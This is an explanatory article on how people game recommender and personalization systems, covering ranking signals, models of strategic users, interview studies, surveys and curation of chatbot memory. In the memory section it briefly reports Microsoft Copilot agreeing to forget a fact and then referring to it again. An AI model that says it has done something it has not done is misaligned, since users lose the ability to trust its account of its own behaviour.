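# How users game recommender and personalization algorithms, and what the models learn from it

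## How recommenders learn from behaviour, and what it means to game them

A recommender system is software that decides which videos, songs, posts or products to show each person when there are far too many to look through. Amazon deployed the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media platforms adopted the technique only in the 2010s, and ByteDance then built TikTok almost entirely around it. All these systems record what people watch, skip, like, search for and buy, estimate from that record what each person wants, and use the estimate to choose what to show next.

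Many people know this, and some of them act on it. They swipe past a video they would have enjoyed to avoid getting fifty more like it, or they press "like" on something that bored them. Gaming a recommender, in this sense, means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on the algorithm, which is sometimes closer to giving instructions than to cheating.

### From signals to a ranking

A signal is any recorded act from which a system infers preferences. YouTube lists its main signals as a user's watch history, searches, channel subscriptions, likes, dislikes and "Not interested" selections. Likes, dislikes and "Not interested" are explicit signals, which people give to express an opinion. Watch time and skips are implicit signals, which are by-products of using the service. Platforms rely on implicit signals because they have far more of them. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*,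 a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes YouTube researchers who trained their model on completed watches for this reason. Narayanan also estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos, leaves a record of over half a million videos.

To rank items using this record, the system first narrows the full catalogue to a set of candidates with a fast, rough filter. A model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, and the system sorts them by that prediction. In 2012 YouTube switched from predicting clicks, which had rewarded lurid thumbnails, to predicting watch time. Other platforms predict several responses and rank by a weighted sum.

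X is the easiest case to describe because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version, in which the main timeline starts from some 1,700 posts. A model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in 15 ways, such as liking, replying or reposting, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the post's base score. Later steps adjust that score. With the default settings, for instance, the score of a reply from an account the user does not follow is multiplied by 0.5625. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) lists the 15 responses in a separate release from January 2026. They include dwell time, profile clicks and four responses that count against a post ("not interested", block, mute and report). Neither release discloses the weights that X actually uses.

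The missing weights matter to anyone who wants to influence a feed because they determine how much each action counts, and they change over time. According to internal documents that Narayanan discusses, Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and in 2020 the company cut the figure to 1.5. A user still relying on the 2018 formula after that would have greatly overestimated how much a reshare counted relative to a like.

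Much of a recommender's prediction comes from other people's behaviour. Collaborative filtering predicts one user's tastes from the behaviour of similar users, and the main evidence that two users are similar is that they engaged with the same things. TikTok explains this to its users with the example of another user who has engaged with two of the same videos. A common way to do this at scale, and the basic model in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), is to represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, which is a point in a shared space. A user's predicted affinity for an item can then be the dot product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If the entries stood for "funny" and "informative", a user at (0.9, 0.1) would have an affinity of 0.9 for a purely funny video at (1, 0). In practice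 nobody labels the entries, and training finds the numbers that best reproduce past behaviour. A signal from one user changes the estimates of both the user and the item, so it can slightly change what strangers see.

The cold start is the period when a recommender has little or no data about a new user. TikTok (2023) starts the feed from interests that a new user states. Language and location also help at first but matter less as behaviour accumulates. The system can also explore by showing varied items to find out which ones the user likes. Simulations often make this stage purely random. *T-RECS* (2021), a software tool for studying recommenders, reproduces an earlier simulation in which users receive random items for the first 10 or 50 steps before the model starts recommending. Early signals presumably have more influence because the model has little other data.

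A deployed recommender trains on data that it helped to produce. Its recommendations determine which items people can respond to, their responses go into the next round of training, and the retrained model makes the next recommendations. Chaney (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, named this loop algorithmic confounding and found in simulation that it makes users behave more alike than their tastes warrant. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the effect depended on the recommender. Some models made users' purchases much more alike, while others made them slightly more varied.

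### The exogeneity assumption

To read a preference off a click, a platform has to assume something about where the click came from. The usual assumption is that a response depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that chose it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call this exogeneity, and illustrate it with a skipped YouTube video. If the user would have skipped that video whatever algorithm had served it, then the skip reflects the user's taste, and YouTube can safely recommend less of the same. In symbols, the assumption is that

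P(response | item, algorithm) = P(response | item).

A feedback loop can make data lopsided without changing what each response means. If a system shows someone almost nothing but cooking videos, it will have no evidence about their taste in music, but each recorded response still means what it appears to mean. A user who adapts to the algorithm causes a different problem, because skipping the same video then means different things under different algorithms. Cen and colleagues conclude that data gathered under one algorithm then cannot reliably predict what the user would do under another, which a platform needs to know whenever it considers changing its algorithm.

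The assumption was never exactly true, even of people who don't think about the algorithm. For example, users pay more attention to posts near the top of a feed, and the algorithm determines which posts appear there. Engineers try to correct for this effect. Deliberate adaptation is harder to correct for because it depends on what each user believes about the algorithm.

### Naive and strategic users

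Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, give definitions precise enough to test. Let Z be an item and B the user's behaviour in response to it. A behaviour can bundle several acts, such as "listen for 50 seconds and click like". Let U(Z, B) be the payoff the user gets from responding to that item in that way. The naive user responds to each item with the behaviour that pays best at once:

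naive(Z) = the B that maximizes U(Z, B).

Nothing in this formula refers to the algorithm or to the future. The strategic user looks ahead over T steps and holds a belief, A, about how the algorithm works. A is a rule that takes the history of items and behaviours so far and returns the next item. The strategic user picks a policy π, meaning a rule for responding to whatever item comes up, so as to maximize the expected sum of payoffs:

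strategic = the π that maximizes E[ U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) ],

where each new item follows from the history according to A. When T is 1 there is no future to plan for, and the strategic user behaves just like the naive one. The belief A need not be correct. Only what the user thinks the algorithm does enters the formula.

In the paper's example, a user would enjoy a cat video but believes that showing interest will bring only cat videos from then on, and likes many other kinds of video better. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that watching a cat video is worth 2, watching anything else is worth 3, and skipping is worth 0. Over ten steps, watching the first cat video leads to nine more, for a total of 20. Skipping it leads to nine better videos, for a total of 27, so the strategic user skips. Over two steps, the same user would watch, because watching totals 4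 and skipping totals 3. The user's tastes are the same over both horizons, but a platform that assumed exogeneity would record a cat lover in the two-step case and someone indifferent to cats in the ten-step case.

A user's behaviour depends on their beliefs about the algorithm as much as on their horizon. A user who thinks the algorithm tracks only likes doesn't need to skip the video. They can watch it without liking it, which keeps the enjoyment and avoids the flood of cat videos, for a total of 29. A user who thinks it tracks viewing time might cut the video short. The definitions therefore suggest a test in which researchers change what people believe about the algorithm, or how long they will use it, and see whether their behaviour changes. Cen and colleagues built a music player to run this test.

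The model holds the user's belief fixed, although people presumably revise their beliefs as they watch their feeds change. It also assigns payoffs to items one at a time, so it cannot represent someone who likes cats but wants variety.

As the paper notes, pressing the like button may not change how much a user enjoys the current song. In that case, under the naive formula, the user has no reason to press it or to leave it alone. Someone who presses it to get more songs of that kind is therefore strategic by this definition, even though they are being honest.

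### Acts and aims

"Strategic" therefore covers acts that have quite different effects on what a model learns. Later evidence often combines them, so it helps to name each one.

One strategy is to give more true signals, for example by liking more of the songs one enjoys because likes seem to count, or by marking unwanted posts "not interested". After Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* recommended marking unwanted posts this way. The formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by teaching the algorithm what they did not want. This behaviour violates exogeneity, because the user would press fewer buttons if the algorithm ignored them. But the extra signals are not misleading, so a model that takes them at face value gets a better estimate of what the user wants.

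Users can also withhold true signals, which makes the inferred preference, the model's estimate of what the user wants, fall below the real one. Cen and colleagues describe a Spotify user who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of hearing too many like it, and the cat video is another example. The size of the gap depends on the signal. Not pressing "like" leaves no rating, but watch time always has a value. Narayanan explains that on YouTube, a recommended video that the user does not click on counts as zero minutes watched. With implicit signals like this, hiding an interest often counts as evidence against it.

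The remaining act is giving false signals, such as pressing the heart on a TikTok video one did not enjoy because one likes the creator and hopes to see more of their work. A model that treats the heart as a sign of enjoyment will predict that the user likes that kind of video. Withholding signals and giving false ones both mislead such a model, while giving more true signals does not. A survey that finds many people "training" their feed therefore can't show whether the platform's data are better or worse as a result unless it also covers how they do it.

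People also have different aims. Most of the examples so far are steering, which means choosing signals to change one's own future recommendations. Others want to hide information from the algorithm, such as the participants in the study by Cen and colleagues who reported using "Incognito" mode and obscuring their preferences to avoid being pigeonholed. Still others want to change what other people see, which collaborative filtering makes possible. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats such coordinated efforts separately from individuals' attempts to influence their own recommendations. The formula for the strategic user fits steering best because its payoffs come only from the items that the user receives. Unless one redefines U, it doesn't cover a person who would accept a worse feed in exchange for privacy or for a stranger's attention to a cause.

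Any of the acts can serve any of the aims. For example, someone who wants a song to reach more listeners may give it a sincere like or play it on repeat with the sound off.

### Junk food, creators and fake accounts

Users' behaviour can misrepresent what they want even when they aren't trying to game the recommender. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. The paper models such a person as two decision-makers. An impulsive "system 1" moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective "system 2" decides whether to continue only when system 1 does not. A long session can therefore occur because the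 content is worth staying for or because it keeps triggering system 1 after system 2 would have stopped, and session length alone does not distinguish the two. The platform in this model aims only to improve the user's welfare, but it can still reduce it because it treats behaviour as preference.

Cen and colleagues distinguish strategic behaviour from the lapses of self-control that Kleinberg and colleagues model. The two can mislead a platform in opposite directions: the party guest overstates a liking for chips through lack of control, while the Spotify user understates a liking for a song by exercising control. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, System 2 anticipates its own future lapses but never considers what the platform will learn from its clicks.

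The same person can be both inconsistent and strategic. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose system 2 decides whether to open an item and whose system 1 decides how long they stay, while an algorithm tries to maximize the time they spend. Suppose a tempting video holds them for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for five. To make recommending the tempting video yield less viewing time on average, they must refuse it more than half the time it comes up, and each time they miss something they would have enjoyed a little. Only users who look far enough ahead find that worth doing. They use strategy to counter their own inconsistency, and the same log may contain traces of both.

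Content creators also game recommenders, and Boutilier and colleagues expect them to behave more strategically than users do. But creators change the items, while users change their responses to them, and the research on creators is largely a separate literature. Fraud more closely resembles gaming by users. Attackers can invent fake users solely to push an item up the rankings, which computer scientists study as data poisoning. A group of real people who agree to like the same song may leave much the same pattern in the data, but each of their accounts belongs to someone who uses the service and gets the recommendations that follow.

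## Interviews and ethnography: what people do and what they believe

Researchers usually learn what people believe about a recommender by asking them. They have done this since about 2014, first with Facebook users and later mostly with users of TikTok and its Chinese counterparts. They call a user's informal explanation of how an algorithm works a folk theory.

A folk theory can be wrong and still be useful. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* gives an example from a 1986 study of home heating by Willett Kempton. Some people think a thermostat works like a tap, letting in more heat the further they turn it. It works more like a switch that goes on and off to hold a temperature, but people who believe the tap theory sometimes use less energy. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) similarly calls a theory of social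 media "good enough" if it helps users achieve their goals. Interviews are therefore good evidence of why people act as they do, but poor evidence of how platforms work.

### The first folk theories

For *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their News Feed. One version showed the feed beside all the posts their friends had written, so they could see what Facebook had left out. The participants came up with ten theories about how Facebook chooses posts. One was that the more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see. Others were that Facebook favours plain text over photos, or that it picks posts at random. Acting on the first theory, one participant would "like" a post and then hide it, to show appreciation without getting more of the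 same.

People who had a theory about their feed did not always know how to act on it. Quartz reports that when the researchers asked participants how they would change their feeds, the participants used only two of the ten theories, the one about interacting with friends and one that said settings such as the hide button shaped the feed. Eight of the 40 could not think of any way to change their feeds. Fewer than half had known before the study that an algorithm chose the posts they saw, so the rest must have formed their theories during it.

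For *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) spent nine months searching Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm, wrote to 47 of the people who had made them, and interviewed by email the 25 who agreed. Bucher uses "algorithmic imaginary" to mean people's ideas of what algorithms are and should be, and what those ideas lead them to do. Rachel (the names are pseudonyms) was "clicking consciously everyday" to influence her feed. Jessa liked contradictory things to confuse the algorithm. Lucas went out of his way to like and comment on friends' posts because he thought this would put the posts in more people's feeds. Most of the 25 had experimented with the algorithm in some way, which is roughly what one would expect from a sample of people who tweet about it.

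To find out where such theories come from, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at an American university about how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decides who sees a post. Each participant arranged cards naming possible ranking factors into a model of the platform, then received more cards with factors they had not mentioned. Nearly nine in ten relied on things they had noticed on the platform, and half combined these with what they had heard from friends or read elsewhere. One participant suspected that likes mattered and became convinced when her boyfriend, who had got the idea from Reddit, confirmed it.

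About 61 percent of the participants held their theories loosely. One tripled the number of factors in their theory after seeing the second set of cards, and another stated a theory as fact but called it guesswork when challenged. These beliefs were patchier than the fixed rule in the formal model of a strategic user. The interview itself also changed some of them, so the theory a participant held at the end of the session may not be the one they use when scrolling. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, a study of LGBTQ+ users, DeVito (2021) argues that people also have to keep re-evaluating their theories because platforms change.

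### A catalogue of tactics

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest list of tactics, drawn from interviews with 34 users of Chinese platforms between December 2022 and April 2023. Most were 18 to 25 years old, and most used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), where people choose posts from a page of previews. The most common tactics were marking posts "Not interested" (21 people), ignoring or swiping past them (20) and starting a new search (19).

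Over the same winter, Vera and Ghosh interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they were trying to get rid of (*They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, 2025). Nine users scrolled past these videos quickly, and four tried to crowd them out by engaging more with other videos.

| Tactic | Belief behind it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Swiping past fast | The app measures how long one stays on a video | A TikTok user swipes "really fast" so that the app won't think they want to watch (Vera and Ghosh) |
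| Searching to seed a topic | A search updates the user's profile | A woman starts a new kind of search to override a repetitive feed (Li and colleagues) |
| Rewatching or lingering | Watch time counts as interest | TikTok users replay videos they like on purpose (Vera and Ghosh) |
| Liking to see more | A like brings similar videos | A TikTok user likes videos in the genres they enjoy (Vera and Ghosh) |
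| Following accounts as "seeds" | The feed favours followed accounts and related posts | A woman follows 6,000 accounts without caring whose they are (Li and colleagues) |
| Reporting a video | A report is a stronger signal than other feedback | A TikTok user reports "bigoted" videos to train the algorithm (Vera and Ghosh) |
| Filtering keywords | The algorithm will infer the wider topic | A TikTok user filters seven wedding words, but wedding videos arrive under other hashtags (Vera and Ghosh) |
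| Staying away | The system "cools down" | A man swamped with AI videos stops using the app and finds fewer on his return (Li and colleagues) |
| Talking near the phone | The app listens | One participant talks loudly about topics they want to see (Li and colleagues) |
| Liking contradictory things | Mixed signals blur the profile | Jessa, on Facebook (Bucher) |

Most of these tactics, such as swiping away at top speed from a disliked video or replaying a liked one, exaggerate a real preference. Jessa's contradictory likes are the only clear attempt in the table to mislead. Searching to break up a repetitive feed is harder to classify, because the user does want variety but the model may learn a preference for the particular topic they searched for. If the same held for users at large, which forty-eight interviews can't establish, much of what people call gaming would improve the platforms'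 data.

The interviews and ethnography contain surprisingly little evidence that users skip things they enjoy, as in the cat-video example. Li and colleagues open their paper with a design student called Ariela, who skips videos she normally enjoys in the hope that Douyin will show her something different, but they do not identify her as a participant. The closest case in the interviews is a man who already had badminton in his feed and, when he wanted to customize it, spent more time on videos about his new interest, snowboarding. In doing so, he partly withheld a true signal of his interest in badminton.

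Li and colleagues also recorded which signals participants mentioned with each aim. When participants wanted more variety, they used implicit signals in 24 of 29 instances, most often a new search. When they wanted to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts, they used explicit ones in 10 of 12. One woman marked a post "Not interested" only if she "deeply detested" it, and otherwise swiped. Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback, because the user means it as a message while the platform treats it as a by-product of watching. A swipe may mean that someone dislikes a video or has seen enough of its kind, and the platform can't tell which from the swipe alone.

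The participant counts don't show how common a tactic is. In Li and colleagues' study, 21 of 34 participants used the "Not interested" option, compared with two of 14 in Vera and Ghosh's. The platforms differed, and the two TikTok users said the button was hard to find. Recruitment also differed, since Vera and Ghosh asked volunteers to describe content they consistently tried to avoid.

That last point also affects what we can learn from the interviews about whether users succeed. Vera and Ghosh coined the term "algorithmic persistence" for unwanted content that keeps coming despite a user's efforts, and found many cases of it. But people who had solved the problem with their first few swipes had little reason to volunteer. Li and colleagues heard more mixed reports. Many participants saw their feeds change after a search, while one suspected that the platform was reducing unwanted posts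 a little at a time to see whether she noticed. Memory and coincidence can produce either impression, so answering the question requires controlled accounts. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used such accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* and found that unwanted topics often return once an account stops signaling disinterest.

### Why people do it

The most common reasons for gaming a feed are mundane. Of Li and colleagues' 34 participants, 23 wanted more relevant posts and 18 wanted more variety. Several spoke of an "information cocoon", a feed so closely fitted to past behaviour that it shows nothing new. One woman disliked the platform because she felt it was "deliberately trying to please you".

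A related complaint is that the feed is based on a wrong picture of the user. Bucher's participant Lena had added most of her Facebook friends while at high school in rural Texas. She now lived in New York and voted Democratic, but her feed was full of conservative posts, so she posted more about the Democrats to counter them. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants thought TikTok showed them sexually suggestive videos simply because it assumed men wanted such videos.

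Some users have more at stake in being recognized correctly. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Crystal*, describe personalized feeds as reflecting users' many-sided and changing sense of themselves. For *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm*, Simpson, Hamann and Semaan (2022) interviewed LGBTQ+ TikTok users in 2020, when the press was reporting that the app suppressed queer content. Simpson says in a University of Colorado Boulder account of the work that many people on the app were nonetheless having an "I'm seeing me" moment, which felt like a huge validation. The researchers treated the effort to control the feed as domestication, the process of fitting a technology into one's routines and values. Participants enjoyed TikTok but felt they never finished domesticating it, because they could not fully control their digital selves.

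*We're not all construction workers* (2024) describes a similar struggle, drawing on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59. Participants used the app's features to build feeds that affirmed their identity, but violent or stereotyped videos kept appearing.

*Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 US TikTok users who believed that the algorithm held back content about marginalized groups, including those defined by race, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ identity. The paper calls this belief the identity strainer theory. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the study, users changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to fit their own feeds to their identities and partly to get suppressed content in front of other people. The interviews cannot establish whether TikTok was suppressing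 anything, but believing that it was is enough to explain why users changed their behaviour.

Users also try to change their feeds because the content distresses them. Vera and Ghosh's participants wanted to escape topics such as weight loss and horror. One woman's feed filled with "perfect lifestyle" videos of people getting up at five to exercise and study, and when she could not get rid of them, she deleted her account.

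Shared phones and accounts cause a different problem because they mix signals from more than one person. One man's friend borrowed his phone to search for a health problem, and videos about antibiotics stayed in the man's feed from then on. He wanted to block the creators, but his wife, who shared the account and made videos herself, thought that would be unfair to them. Other participants told Vera and Ghosh that a single search of their own had dominated their feeds for weeks. Some people who believe searches have this much influence use them as a tool, while others regret them.

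Many of Li and colleagues' interviewees objected to platforms monitoring them, but only two had changed their feeds out of concern for privacy, both by turning personalization off. One did not know "whether it really worked", and the other turned it back on after finding the unpersonalized posts dull.

Some people choose their signals out of consideration for strangers. One of Li and colleagues' participants avoided "Not interested" and swiped instead, because she believed that if enough people pressed the button, the post might not reach those who needed it. In effect, she treated the button as a vote, which is roughly how collaborative filtering would use it. Swiping gave the platform a weaker signal than her real opinion. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) covers fans who organize to send stronger signals.

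### Curating an assistant's memory

AI assistants now personalize their answers too. ChatGPT's memory feature saves details from conversations and uses them in later ones. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter recalls that ChatGPT saved a dislike of lentils after a single request for a vegetarian meal plan without them. This resembles the way one TikTok search can take over a feed, but a chatbot's user can correct it in words. Axios suggests telling ChatGPT "Remember this" or "Don't remember this."

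For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, most of them young and highly educated, about chatbot memory. The users' main tactic was to control what they shared. One filtered out personal data before typing, another erased identifying details, and others would not share political views, a home address or unpublished papers. One participant found that the chatbot kept revising code to fit an old requirement, and started "a completely new environment" to avoid this.

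Whether starting a new chat works as a reset depends on what the system stores. Several participants believed that memory lasts only as long as one conversation, so a new chat would erase it. A new chat does not erase saved memories, though it may help when a chatbot is stuck on an earlier instruction, and Zhang and colleagues note that people confused the two situations. Participants also wanted tools they did not have, such as an incognito window or a way to switch between identities. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of emotional support chatbots, a participant who had just vented wanted to decide whether the chatbot could bring the subject up again.

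An assistant may still use a fact after a user deletes it from memory. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives the example of a user who removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot agreed, then referred to the fact again because it was still in the chat history. According to OpenAI's help page, turning ChatGPT's memory off does not delete past chats, and turning it on again may create new memories from them. *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that such controls leave users to notice what the system should not have kept and fix it one memory at a time.

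Many users don't notice what a system learns about them. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what the chatbot remembered about them.

Chat records supplement the interviews here. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested and donated. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, and the researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found a request in only 84 cases, or 4 percent, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent without being asked. Deliberate curation looks less rare when counted by person, since 25 of the 80 had asked for at least one update.

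Both figures are probably too low. The search words listed in the paper are English, but most of the donors lived in Europe, and the method does not count edits people made in the settings menu. It would also miss the main tactic Zhang and colleagues heard about, deciding not to type a fact, because that leaves no entry to count.

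## Surveys: how many people say they do it

In the main surveys on the subject, between a third and two-thirds of users say they have tried to influence their own feeds. The surveys cover different groups of people and different platforms, and they count different acts, from muting an account to giving a thumbs-up to a song one hates. Only one survey allows even a rough estimate of how many people hold back from things they enjoy, which is about one in ten.

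### The figures

The earliest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, based on a survey of 3,413 US Facebook users in May and June 2018. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked a related question for its 2023 Digital News Report, which surveyed 93,000 online news consumers in 46 markets (University of Oxford, 2023). Nielsen (2023) reports the main result in *Five reasons for evidence-based optimism from the Digital News Report 2023*.

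Three smaller surveys accompanied academic work on strategic users. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 TikTok users to inform a mathematical model. Cen and colleagues followed their music-player experiment with a questionnaire about real platforms. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 people about their own feeds and other people's.

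| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,413 US Facebook users, May–June 2018 | Whether they had tried to influence the content of their news feed | About a third had |
| Digital News Report (Nielsen) | Online news consumers in 46 markets, 2023 | Whether they had used settings such as follow, unfollow, mute and block to try to change which stories they saw | About 65 percent of under-35s and 55 percent of older people had |
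| Haupt and colleagues | 100 US TikTok users on Mechanical Turk, December 2022–January 2023 | "Which actions do you take to curate" the content in your TikTok feed? | Nearly 60 percent described an action |
| Cen and colleagues | About 650 participants in the experiment, published 2024 | "Do you ever try to 'talk' to your algorithm or 'hide' things from it?" (two examples followed) | 47 percent yes, 28 percent no, 25 percent unclear |
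| Fedorova and colleagues, own feed | 100 US users of Prolific, 7 May 2025 | Whether they had ever intentionally interacted with an item, or avoided doing so, to change their own recommendations | 68 had interacted, 62 had avoided |
| Fedorova and colleagues, others' feeds | The same 100 people | The same, for other people's recommendations | 20 had interacted, 20 had avoided, 32 had done at least one |

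No two research teams asked the same question, so the higher figures since 2018 do not show that the habit has spread.

### Settings, follows and likes

Much of the behavior reported in the two large surveys is the use of controls for their stated purpose. Of the Facebook users who had tried to influence their feeds, 81 percent had followed or unfollowed groups or organizations, and 76 percent had told Facebook they wanted more or less of some kind of content. Someone who unfollows a group to see less of it is trying to influence their feed, but the platform interprets the act correctly if it takes it at face value.

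A smaller share, about a quarter of Facebook users, had used likes, shares or comments to influence their feeds. Pew Research Center found that 70 percent of those who had tried to influence their feeds had liked, shared or commented on certain types of content. The share of all users who had tried was 36 or 37 percent, a more exact figure than "about a third" that can be calculated from how much control users thought people had over their feeds. Half of those who saw a lot of control had tried, compared with 40 percent of those who saw a little and 24 percent of those who saw none. These groups made up 14, 57 and 28 percent of users (the middle figure is from Fortune (2018)).

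The Digital News Report question doesn't mention likes, searches or watch time, so it counts people who mute an irritating account but may miss those who steer their recommendations only by what they watch. Answers also vary between countries. Nieman Lab's *People don't want robots picking their headlines* (2023), an article by two of the report's researchers, reports that 1,205 people in the United States and 910 in the United Kingdom had tried to change what they saw. Each national sample had about 2,100 people, so the shares are roughly 58 and 43 percent. That 15-point gap, on the same question in the same year, is larger than some of the gaps between surveys.

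In Haupt and colleagues' survey, which does count watching, 21 percent of respondents said they made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17 percent said they gave explicit feedback such as likes and follows. The first figure is hard to interpret because people who aren't trying to influence the algorithm also watch more of what they like. A respondent who writes that they watch cooking videos to get more cooking videos may be describing a plan or explaining afterwards why their feed is full of cooking.

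The same problem applies to an ordinary like, which counts as steering only if the user meant it to influence recommendations. The researchers have to rely on what respondents say about their intentions.

### How the wording affects the answer

Haupt and colleagues tried not to lead their respondents. They tested drafts on groups of ten people and never used the word "strategize". But they asked which actions people take to curate their feeds, which presupposes that people take some, so anyone who took none had to contradict the question. Earlier questions had also asked respondents to explain why TikTok showed them certain videos, partly to get them thinking about their own curation. Perhaps surprisingly, about 40 percent still described no such actions.

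Cen and colleagues followed their question with two examples: giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar songs, and avoiding an advertisement for fear of getting more like it. Examples can help people recognize a habit they have never named, but they also give respondents an answer they can repeat. The respondents had just finished an experiment about how an algorithm learns from behaviour, so the subject was fresh in their minds. But the word "hide" may have discouraged people who steer the algorithm honestly from saying yes. One respondent who denied steering the algorithm described themselves as "blatantly" honest about their feelings.

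The 47 percent figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the free-text answers. They had ChatGPT classify them in ten separate sessions, counting an answer as "yes" only if the person anticipated the effect on later recommendations and changed their behaviour because of it. The share of "yes" answers had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions, so a single session could easily have produced 30 or 65 percent. If all the unclear answers came from people who do steer their recommendations, the true share among these respondents would be about 72 percent.

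Fedorova and colleagues used the most neutral wording of the three. They explained that "intentionally" meant having a specific purpose in mind, and offered the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". But they asked whether people had *ever* done it, so someone who liked a single video for this reason years ago would count the same as someone who does it every day. This may be why their 68 percent is the highest figure in the table.

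Self-reports can also be too low, because people who adapt without noticing would answer "no". In the music-player experiment, even participants who said they had not changed their behaviour pressed "like" and "dislike" more when told that those buttons mattered.

### Who answered

Mechanical Turk and Prolific are marketplaces where people do small online tasks for pay. Fedorova and colleagues paid $2.70 for a survey that took about eight and a half minutes, and accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 95 on Prolific. People whose access to work depends on a score may think more than most about how platforms judge behaviour. If so, these samples overstate how common steering is.

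Age probably biases the TikTok survey in the other direction. About half of the respondents were between 40 and 69, older than TikTok's users in general. On Facebook, 46 percent of users under 50 had tried to influence their feeds, compared with 28 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 19 percent of those 65 and over. If TikTok's users follow the same pattern, a sample of typical age would have reported more curation.

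Even without these biases, 100 people are too few for a precise estimate. In a random sample of that size, a result of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The platform also matters, since TikTok's feed depends almost entirely on recommendations, while a Facebook user in 2018 could change much of theirs by choosing friends and groups. Beliefs about the platform may matter more than its design. Facebook users who thought people had a lot of control were twice as likely to have tried to influence their feeds as those who thought people had none. Believing in control may encourage people to try, or trying and succeeding may lead them to believe in it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it counts failed attempts the same as successful ones.

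### Holding back and pretending

None of the headline figures measures how many people mislead the recommender. The 62 people who told Fedorova and colleagues that they had avoided interacting with something include everyone who scrolled quickly past a video they disliked, which gives the recommender accurate information about their tastes.

The best evidence comes from another question, in which Haupt and colleagues asked respondents what they would do differently in a private mode where TikTok did not record what they watched. Nine of the 100 said they would watch things they now avoid because those things would clog their feeds. These people are like the user in the cat-video example. Another nine would explore new kinds of content, and ten would watch things they did not want to be associated with, such as embarrassing videos. Fifty-nine would change nothing, and 14 of them explained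 that they did not want to lose personalization.

The answers are about an imaginary feature, and people writing a few sentences mention only what comes to mind, so the true share who hold back could well be higher than nine percent. Still, the question is useful because it doesn't suggest to respondents that anyone tries to influence their feed.

There are examples of people sending false signals, but no count of how many do. One TikTok user presses "like" on animal and comedy videos they don't care for when their feed gets too dark. A participant in the music-player study gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. A YouTube user presses "like" on things they dislike and "dislike" on things they enjoy, to stay unpredictable.

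Haupt and colleagues also tested whether people could choose an indirect signal. They asked respondents which of three videos they would engage with to get more sports content: a beard-cutting tutorial, a song performed in a historic venue or a makeup tutorial. Most chose the beard-cutting tutorial. In explaining this and three similar choices, more than half relied on which content is traditionally associated with men or women. Many people can evidently reason about which kinds of content an algorithm might link, but respondents were given the goal, so the results don't show that people do this on their own.

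### Other people's feeds

Fewer people try to influence what others see. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 92 of the 100 respondents thought their behaviour affected their own recommendations, but only 57 thought it affected other people's, and 28 were unsure. Thirty-two had tried to influence other people's recommendations, eight of them by both interacting with some items and avoiding others.

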